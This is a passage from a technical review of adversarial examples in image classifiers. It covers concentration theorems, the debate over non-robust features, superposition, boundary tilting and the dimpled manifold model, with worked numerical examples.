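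With a million training points, 325 of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. The network's output on a random point depends a little on every axis, so the mistakes cancel, but an attacker can move along the worst axis. Ordinary training doesn't reliably prevent this. When the researchers started from a perfect network and kept training it, the average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps they could find errors by attacking it.

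Other methods can solve the problem with less data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres, trained on a modest number of points. The classifier relies on the fact that two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart. With these radii, two points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. Perturbing a point by a length ε changes its distance to any other point by at most ε, so distances still indicate which sphere the point is on after a small perturbation.

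The limit seems to be looser for real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the digits but is on average 6.59 away from a digit. An attack on a real network with a 0.7% error rate found errors that were on average 1.3 away. An MNIST network could therefore be much more robust without becoming more accurate on ordinary digits.

### What errors in noise imply

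Networks make far more errors on noisy images than on clean ones, and Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used these errors to predict how close adversarial examples should be. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance r. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. The part of the noise that points straight at the boundary also has standard deviation σ, however many values the image has, and the network makes an error when that part exceeds r. For an error rate of 1%, the boundary must therefore be 2.33 standard deviations away:

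r = 2.33σ

With σ = 0.1, the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, which for 3,072 values is about 5.5, or 24 times the distance to the boundary. This is the same square-root-of-dimension gap that separates worst-case from random directions. In three dimensions the noise would have a length of only 0.17, so an error 0.23 away would not be surprising.

Ford and colleagues measured both quantities on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For most images, the nearest error PGD could find was about as far away as the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. Given how often these networks fail in noise, we don't need a strangely shaped boundary to explain why their adversarial examples are so close. This leaves unexplained why networks fail on noisy images that people can still recognise.

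The prediction for a clean image depends on the boundary being nearly flat. Ford and colleagues also give a result that holds for a boundary of any shape, but only for noisy images. If noise of scale σ causes errors 1% of the time, at least half of the noisy images lie within 2.33σ of an error. The clean image can be much farther from one. Suppose σ = 0.1 and a network made errors only on inputs more than 5.71 from the clean image. About 1% of the noisy images would fall in that region and the others would be close to it, but no perturbation shorter than 5.71 would fool the network on the clean image.

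Noise can also help expose gradient masking, since a noise test uses no gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had masked gradients and found that they did not improve robustness to noise. However, the test can miss real robustness. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD resisted small perturbations better but was no more robust to noise.

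### Classes that occupy a tiny volume

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) challenges the premise that each class is widely spread. It first proves that a robust classifier requires at least one class to be concentrated. If a classifier makes errors on at most a share δ of inputs under l2 perturbations of up to ε, then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its inputs inside a set whose volume shrinks like e^(−εn) as the number of dimensions n grows.

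A robustly classified input must lie inside its class's region, at least ε from the boundary, and removing even a thin outer layer from a high-dimensional region removes almost all of its volume. For a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, removing the outer 1% of the radius leaves less than one ten-trillionth of the volume.

I'll follow Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues in calling such classes "localised".

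 The paper's own word is "concentrated", which invites confusion with concentration of measure.

Localisation alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that few inputs of one class lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Under both conditions, a robust classifier exists. It gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class's set and loses accuracy only where these enlarged sets overlap.

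One of their examples shows how this avoids the earlier bound. On a high-dimensional sphere, they place one class in a cap of radius 0.1 around a point P, with its distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The first class is so dense near P that the bound's density term is infinite, and the bound guarantees nothing. A flat cut along the edge of the cap is a robust classifier, since a perturbation of 0.01 can push only a tenth of the first class across it, and nearly all of the second class is far away.

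Pal and colleagues argue that photographs must be localised because people classify them robustly. This is plausible, but nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so nobody has tested human vision with the kind of attack that breaks networks. Their theorem also doesn't provide a general method for finding the robust classifier.

Low-dimensional data can also have adversarial examples. According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, Alhussein Fawzi, Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi proved that every classifier has adversarial examples on images that a smooth generator produces from Gaussian random numbers. The concentration occurs among the random numbers, and a small change to them changes the image only slightly. Even so, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that concentration alone probably does not explain adversarial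 examples in practice.

### The same pictures at higher resolution

Shafahi and colleagues proved that increasing the dimension of images by adding pixels need not make robust classification harder. When they enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a square block, the best achievable robustness grew in proportion to the l2 length of the images. They also compared enlarged digits with 3,136 values and CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training, and they attribute this difference to the greater variety of images within each CIFAR-10 class.

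But copied pixels add no detail. In a June 2026 study, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures for which the network had to identify the image generator.

To measure localisation, they computed the volume of the smallest box around each class, aligned with the directions in which the class's images vary. They wrote the volume as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means a more localised class. As the images grew from 32 to 96 pixels a side, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for seeds, from 0.82 to 2.27 for food and from 1.28 to 2.70 for generated pictures. With λ = 0.80, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee unless the perturbation changes a typical value by at least about half its full range.

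Part of the rise in λ may come from the method. The researchers needed more images than dimensions, so they produced at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating and cropping the originals. Each 96-by-96-pixel image has 27,648 values, so the images barely outnumber the dimensions, and a box fitted to them will tend to be too thin. The study also didn't measure how well separated the classes are, so it shows that one requirement for robustness probably holds but doesn't establish that a robust classifier exists.

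The classes fit the premise of the inevitability argument less well, yet attacks became easier. The researchers trained 192 networks, using four architectures and four training or defence methods, and measured the perturbation size needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives the result for the most robust network at each resolution, converted from their mean squared errors.

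| Pictures | Typical change per value, 64 pixels | Typical change per value, 400 pixels | l2 length, 64 pixels | l2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Food | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generated pictures | 2.1/255 | 0.4/255 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

"Easier" here means a smaller change to each value. The total l2 length of the perturbation grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7, while the l2 length of the images grew about 6.25 times. This result falls between two predictions. If robustness had grown in proportion to the length of the images, as it can when pixels are copied, the perturbations would also have grown about 6.25 times. If the networks had behaved like the untrained ones that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues analysed, the length of the perturbations would have stayed about the same.

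Forcing a particular wrong label required little extra perturbation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that, for evenly spread data, an attacker needs only a fixed additional distance, about 1.5 even if the target class fills just a thousandth of the cube. In the experiments, targeted perturbations were on average 1.5 to 2 times as long as untargeted ones. The theorem can't explain this result because it also assumes that the classes are not localised.

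These findings describe networks trained with current methods, and a better classifier might not show the same trend. The researchers leave open whether the trend is caused by the geometry, the data or the networks.

### How much of the space a class region spans

Salvatore and colleagues argued in March 2026 that what matters is the dimension of the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, not the dimension of the images or of the space around them. They call this set a perceptual manifold and sample it by starting from an image of random noise and following the gradient until the network gives the chosen class a probability above 90%.

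They measure dimension mainly by the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their main perpendicular directions, the ratio is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The ratio equals 1 if the samples vary in only one direction and 10 if they vary equally in ten. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real images of a class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real images.

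Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class region fills so much of the space that every image is close to it. They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the more robust ones had lower-dimensional class regions, though the ratio was still about 250 for the most robust. Lower-dimensional regions were also farther from the starting noise.

The figure of 3,060 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search starts from uniform noise, which varies equally in every direction. A million images of pure noise, the same number as in the experiment, would give a measured participation ratio of about 3,063 without any network. The result mainly shows that the search hardly had to change the noise to reach the class region. That is a real weakness in the network, but it doesn't show how much of the space the region fills. Starting from noise also makes the link between dimension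 and distance partly automatic, because the less the search changes the noise, the higher the measured dimension stays.

Strictly speaking, these regions have all 3,072 dimensions in every network, robust or not, because a network's outputs change continuously with its input. The comparison with real images is also uneven, because photographs come from cameras rather than from a search that starts in noise. The set of all pictures that people would call a dog, including noisy ones, would have a higher dimension than a collection of dog photographs.

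The starting noise can't explain everything. Searches on robust networks also started from noise, yet some ended in recognisable horses, dogs and deer, with participation ratios as low as 80. Salvatore and colleagues also started searches from real images and found that the distances closely tracked those from noise, but they didn't check dimension this way.

The correlation across networks doesn't establish the cause either. Adversarial training could make a network robust and, as a side effect, force the search to make larger, more structured changes to the noise. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to have low-dimensional class regions. Training a network to have them and then attacking it would be a more direct test.

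### A nearby boundary still has to be found

Concentration theorems consider only the labels a classifier assigns, so they can show that a boundary is near but not that following the gradient will reach it. For example, the staircase network described earlier has a boundary well within the budget, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Random search rarely finds such a boundary in high dimensions either.

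Shafahi and colleagues suggest that classifiers could be safe in practice, even if adversarial examples are everywhere, if finding those examples is computationally hard. Standard image networks don't have this protection. Their scores are smooth enough, and their gradients steady enough over short distances, for a few gradient steps to reach the decision boundary. Theorems about the volume of class regions can't establish this, because it depends on how the scores vary within those regions.

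## Predictive patterns that a small perturbation can change

Ordinary training produces networks whose scores change steeply over short distances, and theorems about volume don't explain why. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the data, claiming that photographs contain faint patterns that really do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so it learns these patterns along with ears and tails. An attack can then change the network's prediction by reversing the faint patterns.

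### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take a problem with two classes, and write the label y as 1 or −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled so that it averages 0 over the data and has a variance of 1. Its usefulness is the average of y·f(x), which is positive if the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. Its robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has changed each input, within the budget, to make y·f as low as possible:

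average of min{ y·f(x + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive usefulness, but its robust usefulness is below zero.

Suppose each input consists of two independent values that follow bell curves, and the attacker has an l2 budget of 0.5. Each value is a feature, and the table lists the accuracy of a classifier that uses only that value's sign.

| | First value | Second value |
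|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 2 and −2 | 0.2 and −0.2 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 2 | 0.1 |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Robust usefulness | 0.53 | −1.34 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 98% |
| Accuracy under attack | 77% | 0.1% |

The second value predicts the class better than the first, but a small perturbation can more easily make it misleading, because the two classes are only 0.4 apart on it. The most accurate classifier gives it 40 times the weight of the first value. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but its decision boundary is only 0.25 from the average input of each class, compared with 2 for a classifier that uses the first value alone.

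Ilyas and colleagues analyse problems of this type, using two bell-shaped clouds of data. They prove that training against an attacker makes the classifier act as if every direction were noisier than it is, with the largest effect on directions that have little noise. At λ = 4, a moderate setting of their formula, the second value's weight falls from 40 times the first's to about 1.5 times. The boundary moves out to 1.3, and accuracy drops to 87%.

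### Training on images stripped of non-robust features

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter. Their first experiment on CIFAR-10 had three steps:

1. Train a network on adversarial examples with an l2 budget of 0.5, so that it relies mostly on robust features.
2. For each training image x, take an unrelated training image and change it by gradient descent until the network's last hidden layer responds to it as it does to x.
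3. Give the result x's label, and train a new network on these rebuilt images in the ordinary way.

The starting image is unrelated to the label, so features that the robust network ignores should no longer predict the label. As a control, the researchers rebuilt the images with a standard network. They tested all the networks in the table on normal CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Accuracy without an attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
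|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt with the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images gave a network some robustness, although much less than adversarial training did. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on the data as well as on the training method. The control images mostly look like the unrelated pictures they started from, yet a network trained on them classified 87.68% of normal images correctly.

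Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, later questioned the robustness in the third row. They trained four kinds of network on rebuilt images. A small convolutional network kept 52.9% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with an l∞ budget of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 0%, and the other three networks fell below 1%. The networks had become extremely confident, which is a known cause of gradient masking. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the small network at 52.2%, while the targeted version with the DLR loss reduced it to 0%.

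This result may be largely due to how they trained. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, point out that Tsilivis and colleagues left out data augmentation, which randomly alters training images to add variety, and that this makes a large difference. In Li and colleagues' own test on rebuilt images, accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.9% at an l2 budget of 0.5, not far below the original 21.85%. Ilyas and colleagues had also tried up to 2,500 PGD steps and a margin-based loss, which should work even against an overconfident network, and accuracy fell by no more than two points. So the original network probably did have some real robustness, though it was modest. Li and colleagues found almost none when they trained on the rebuilt images with methods that don't use labels. In the worst case, accuracy was only 0.23% at an l∞ budget of 4/255.

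### Learning from images that look mislabelled

In the second, more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class as the target for each training image, ran PGD until a standard network assigned the image to that class, and then labelled the image with the target. A picture of a cat with invisible changes might carry the label "deer". Almost the whole training set looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

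In one version, they picked the target classes at random. In the other, they always used the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". The second version is the harder test because the visible content is misleading. A network that learned from that content would classify real cats as deer and get almost everything wrong.

| Network that PGD attacked | Random targets: correct | Fixed targets: correct | Fixed targets: answers one class too far along |
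|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

With perturbations made on a standard network, the new network was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and followed the visible content only 16.2% of the time. With perturbations made on a robust network, it followed the visible content more often than it was right. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones.

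The fixed-target experiment shows that PGD's perturbations must contain something that real deer also have. This rules out the idea that they exploit only meaningless quirks of the network. A network might, for instance, give a large weight to some combination of pixels that happened to match the labels in its training set but has no connection with real deer. An attacker could use such a quirk to produce the answer "deer", but a new network trained on the results would learn only the quirk and would fail on real photographs.

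In a comment on the paper in the journal Distill, Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was merely copying what the old network had learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the result also holds when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one can't be copying weights. If it is copying features, those features must work on real images, as the researchers originally claimed.

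There is now a partial theory of how this works. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, study networks so wide that training hardly moves any single weight. For the simplest loss, they prove that the perturbation of an image x points along

Σₖ yₖ Φ(x, xₖ) xₖ

plus a remainder that matters less as training time and the input dimension grow. The sum runs over all the training images xₖ, and Φ is a positive weight that depends on how many hidden units x and xₖ switch on together. A perturbation towards class 1 is therefore roughly a blend of the training images in class 1, minus a blend of those in the other class. It looks like noise but carries a condensed version of the training set, and a new network can learn from it.

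Kumano and colleagues also give conditions under which a network trained only on mislabelled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on the clean data. One condition is that two simplified versions of these networks already agree, so the theorem assumes part of what we want to explain. The required width also grows with the square of the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, that square is over nine million before multiplying by any other factors, although about 100 units were enough in their tests on artificial data.

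Nakkiran (2019) points out in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that the experiment has an unpleasant corollary. If someone perturbs every cat in a training set towards "deer" but keeps the correct label "cat", the network learns to associate the hidden deer pattern with "cat", so it calls real deer cats. By this argument, an attacker could invisibly change correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images so that a network trained on them gives the attacker's chosen wrong label 43.7% of the time.

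### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

With random targets, part of the accuracy comes from robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the random-target images using only ten provably robust linear features, and it scored 23.5% on normal images.

A feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs illustrates the leak. An attack that can move it by only 0.1 can't reverse its sign. But if the labels are random, the 1s and −1s cancel on average, leaving a shift of 0.1 towards the assigned label. With fixed targets, the visible feature is strongly associated with the wrong label, and Goh's classifier scored only 6.81%, less than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the fixed-target version for this reason. Goh agrees that the result of that version probably comes mostly from non-robust features.

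Nakkiran's objection is more serious. He built adversarial examples that carry no useful features by having PGD search for perturbations that fool one network while ten others, trained separately on the same data, still give the correct answer. With an l∞ limit of 8/255, these examples fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD examples fooled the two networks 99.6% and 52.1% of the time, respectively.

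He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with the new examples. The resulting network classified 2.5% of normal images correctly, compared with 23.7% with ordinary PGD, and it based its prediction on the visible content 75.9% of the time. So meaningless adversarial examples also exist close to ordinary images, but a standard attack doesn't happen to find them.

Adversarial examples can exist even when the data contain no fragile patterns. In another of Nakkiran's tests, the images are black or white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values running from about −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet18 trained until it had memorised nearly all of its 10,000 images, including the wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test image after changes of 0.01 per pixel. The network had still been robust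 after one pass through the data, but fitting the wrong labels made its scores change steeply in response to small changes in the image.

Engstrom and colleagues accept both findings. They say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing bugs such as overfitting will therefore not remove the problem. I find this reply convincing, though its claim is weaker than the 2019 paper's title suggests.

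They also argue that PGD must add more than a trace of the non-robust features, because a network trained on fixed-target images relies more on them than on the visible ones. That result seems to depend on the attack. In Nakkiran's l∞ version with ordinary PGD, the new network predicted the label that training had paired with an image's visible content more often (40.4%) than the correct label (23.7%). With an l2 budget of 2.5, it predicted the correct label more often (33.2%) than the paired one (27.3%).

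The definition of non-robust features also has a problem. Nakkiran objects that it gives every dataset non-robust features, because one can take any robust feature and change its values only on inputs unlike the real data. Goh builds other examples by adding a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, robust one. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but argue that such mixtures can't explain the fixed-target result, since an attack would reverse only the useless part and the new network would learn the useful part with the wrong label.

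Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature should correlate with the label and also help methods that learn from images without labels, for example by filling in missing patches. They tried three such methods and ordinary training on both kinds of rebuilt image, and divided each accuracy by the accuracy with normal images. The lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones, so they call the non-robust features shortcuts. But the comparison is uneven, because the visible content of the non-robust images comes from an unrelated picture, and training without labels does little to favor a faint pattern over that content. The result limits the sense in which non-robust features are "useful", but it doesn't contradict the 2019 experiments, which were about predicting labels.

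### Why attacks transfer between networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture. The decision boundaries of different models lie close together, which helps explain why the examples transfer, but not why training puts the boundaries there.

If non-robust features are real properties of the data, then two networks that learn from similar images will tend to learn the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses those features will mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues therefore predicted that the architectures best at learning the features a ResNet-50 uses would also be the ones its adversarial examples fool most often. They trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50 and found this pattern. Five data points are not many, but Nakkiran's adversarial examples add a sixth that fits the pattern, since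 they do not transfer to other networks and networks trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images.

The account also predicts weaker transfer between networks that learn different things from the same images. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between a network trained with labels and one trained without them, even when both had the same architecture.

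### Superposition

A more recent explanation starts with how a network stores these patterns internally, which the 2019 account doesn't describe. Researchers who study the internals of networks often assume that a layer represents each concept, such as "furry" or "has wheels", as a direction in the space of its unit activations. They use "feature" to mean a concept represented inside the network this way, whereas Ilyas and colleagues use it to mean any function of the input.

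A layer with n units has room for only n perpendicular directions. If it represents more features than that, some of the directions must overlap, and this is called superposition. The arrangement works because most features are absent from any one image, so they seldom get in each other's way. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with length 1, then reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over the other features i

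The sum is interference. On ordinary images it is small, but an attacker can push many overlapping features at once.

A network might represent three features in two dimensions, with feature 1 pointing right, feature 2 up and feature 3 left. It must identify the strongest feature. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the network's readings of them are a₁ − a₃, a₂ and a₃ − a₁. For an input with strengths (0.8, 0.4, 0), the readings are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.8, so the network correctly outputs 1.

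An attacker who can change each strength by up to 0.15 could lower the first and raise the other two, giving (0.65, 0.55, 0.15). Feature 1 is still the strongest, but the readings are now 0.5, 0.55 and −0.5, so the network outputs 2. Without the change to feature 3, the output would still be 1, even though feature 3 is irrelevant to whether feature 1 is stronger than feature 2. If the three directions were perpendicular, the readings would equal the strengths, and the attacker could change the output only by changing which feature is strongest.

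Whether this task has adversarial examples depends on the angles between the directions as well as the number of features. If the three directions were spread evenly, 120° apart, each reading would be 1.5 times the feature's own strength minus half the total. The strongest feature would then always have the highest reading, so the task would have no adversarial examples.

### Interventions on toy models

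*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, August 2025) tested the idea in small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Researchers can control how much the features overlap by changing how rare each one is in the data, because the network packs in more features when each is rarer.

Small perturbations damaged the reconstruction more as superposition increased. The one clear exception was a dip in vulnerability when the features arranged themselves in opposite pairs. To test the reverse effect, Gorton and Lewis trained the same networks on adversarial examples. These networks represented fewer features, and in one comparison the average overlap between features was about half as large.

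In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (first released in October 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a task like the three-feature example. Each part of the input is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so they could recompute the correct answer after every attack. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attack attempts at each perturbation budget produced no adversarial examples. Robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes while keeping the layer's size fixed.

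They also derived the best perturbation from the overlaps, and its cosine similarity with the perturbation PGD found was between 0.92 and 0.97. These networks are linear, so the gradient of a score difference is the predicted direction, which makes the close match less impressive.

When the same network was trained from different random starts on unrelated features, it arranged the features differently each time, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When certain features occurred together, so that the data favoured one arrangement, 98% transferred. Arrangements that differ only by a rotation have the same overlaps and therefore the same best attacks.

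### Evidence from real image networks

Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition throughout a real image network, so the evidence there is less direct. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. To estimate superposition, they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. The approximation error was smaller for more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but robust networks may also discard many non-robust features, as the 2019 account predicts, and so leave the autoencoder less to reconstruct.

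They also counted how many dictionary entries each image activates. In the network's last stage, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under PGD, as one would expect if attacks push many overlapping features at once. Under FGSM it rose only to 128.

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer of adjustable width just before the class scores. For an attack from one class to another, the overlaps between class directions predict which other scores should rise or fall as side effects. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The 0.89 comes from an unusual network, with an accuracy of 58.7% instead of 89.3%. With only two dimensions, the scores also can't move independently, which guarantees some of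 the correlation.

Without the narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 under the lightest weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), so overlap between class directions explains little about attacks on that network. The correlation rose to 0.79 under the heaviest weight decay, which had squeezed the activations into about six dimensions. Overlaps in earlier layers might explain more, but these experiments didn't measure them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary for them.

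### Where the two accounts compete

Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the data and the attacker's budget, whereas Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to how the network represents the feature. If Stevinson and colleagues are right, the same feature could be robust in a network that gives it a direction perpendicular to those of other features, and fragile in one where it overlaps with them.

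Either cause can produce adversarial examples alone, as simple cases show. The example with two values, one of them tightly clustered, has as many dimensions as features and no overlap, yet the most accurate classifier is easy to fool. In the three-feature example, the network fails only because it has one dimension too few. A larger network would help there, but not in the two-value example. With Nakkiran's black and white images, wrong labels and too much training are enough to produce adversarial examples without either cause.

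The accounts are easier to reconcile on why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Superposition explains transfer only if separate networks arrange their features similarly, and in the toy models the data made them do so. Stevinson and colleagues found that image networks trained from different random starts also had similar overlaps between classes.

The fixed-target experiment is harder to explain by superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, and that a new network learns from those. This would work on normal images only if the new network arranged its features in much the same way as the old one, even with a different architecture. They didn't test this, but researchers could do so with a toy model by repeating the fixed-target experiment on data with no non-robust features and checking whether superposition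 alone is enough for a new network to learn.

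## Boundaries that pass close to the data in directions the data hardly use

A decision boundary can also lie close to every image because of a direction that carries no information about the label. Suppose each input has two values, a and b. In one class, a lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and in the other it lies between −1.5 and −0.5. In both classes, b stays between −0.01 and 0.01.

The upright line a = 0 separates the classes perfectly. So does the line a + 10b = 0, because 10b is never larger than 0.1 and so can't change the sign of the sum. But this second line tilts so far that it runs almost along the data. A point's distance from it is

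|a + 10b| / √(1² + 10²)

The point (1, 0) is about 0.10 from the tilted line, compared with 1 from the upright line. Over all the data, the distances range from 0.5 to 1.5 for the upright line and from 0.04 to 0.16 for the tilted one. The shortest perturbation that takes (1, 0) to the tilted line lowers a by 0.01 and b by 0.10. It barely changes a, the value that separates the classes, but it moves b ten times as far from 0 as it ever gets in the data.

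In the earlier two-value example, the fragile value predicted the class, so a classifier that ignored it lost accuracy. Here b does not predict the class, and the upright line is as accurate as the tilted one.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin rejected the linear explanation of adversarial examples and proposed boundary tilting instead. They measure the tilt from the boundary halfway between the two class averages, perpendicular to the line joining them. Rotating this boundary about the midpoint by an angle δ multiplies its distance from each class average by cos δ. In the example, δ is about 84° and cos δ is about 0.10.

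A boundary can tilt a lot while barely reducing accuracy. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. By the paper's formula, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the points but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

Training may tilt a boundary to fit a few awkward examples. Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s and varied the regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. With the strongest penalty, the boundary tilted by 4°. With weak penalties, the tilt reached about 83°, the training error approached zero, and the error on new digits rose. The perturbations that fooled the weakly penalised classifiers were faint and looked like noise, much like those that fool deep networks.

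They got the same effect with their pictures that are black or white on one side, after replacing 5% of them with pure noise. The boundary tilted by 3° when the classifier tolerated some training errors, and by 87° when it had to fit every picture, because it then used directions in which the noisy pictures happened to differ. Nakkiran's later experiment with wrong labels, described above, resembles this one.

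Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks overfit in a similar, nonlinear way. But overfitting can't be the only cause, because one of their own results shows a severe tilt without it. They whitened the digits, a standard step that rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. This slightly improved accuracy on new digits, but it also magnified rounding errors in directions that should have had no variance, and the boundary ended up about 10⁻¹⁸ from the images. Accuracy on ordinary data therefore can't be used to detect a tilt.

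*Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (Tanay, Andrews and Griffin, 2018) showed that it is easy to make a model more vulnerable by deliberately tilting its decision boundary. This proves that the boundary can be tilted, but not that ordinary training tilts it.

### The dimpled manifold model

Natural images probably vary very little in many directions of the input space. Researchers often assume that they lie on or near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) calls the difference between these two numbers of dimensions the codimension. A robust classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube has as many dimensions as the whole space, but the training data cover only the surface inside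 it. A network can therefore classify every point on the manifold correctly and still have adversarial examples all around the manifold.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose an account of how training places the boundary in this space. They picture the data manifold as a flat sheet halfway up a cube, with red and blue clusters of points on it in a chessboard pattern. When they trained a small network on such data, the boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones, rather than forming the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect.

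In their account, training goes through two phases:

1. **Clinging.** A randomly placed boundary might start well above the sheet, so that every point is below it. The blue points are already on the correct side, so only the red ones push the boundary, and they push it down. A boundary that starts below the sheet gets pushed up. Either way it soon lies close to the data.
2. **Dimpling.** The boundary then bends slightly around each cluster, until each is on the correct side.

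Shallow dimples are enough if the network's score changes steeply with height. A point with a margin of 2 is 1 unit from the boundary if the margin changes by 2 per unit of height, but only 0.1 units away if it changes by 20. A steep slope makes training easier because the boundary needn't bend sharply between neighbouring clusters of different colours. It also gives an attacker a very short route across the boundary, straight up or down.

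Shamir and colleagues could watch both phases in two and three dimensions, but for a CIFAR-10 network they could only measure the average distance from the test images to the boundary. This distance fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. That fits the model, but the distance was already small before training, as expected from the theorems on random networks, so the boundary had little room to move closer to the images.

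They also use the model to explain the experiment in which a network learned from adversarial images with wrong labels. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above the dogs. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε and labels it "dog", and moves each dog up by 2ε and labels it "cat". If the second network's boundary passes ε above the lowered cats, it is ε below the real cats, where the first network's boundary was, so the second network classifies real cats correctly.

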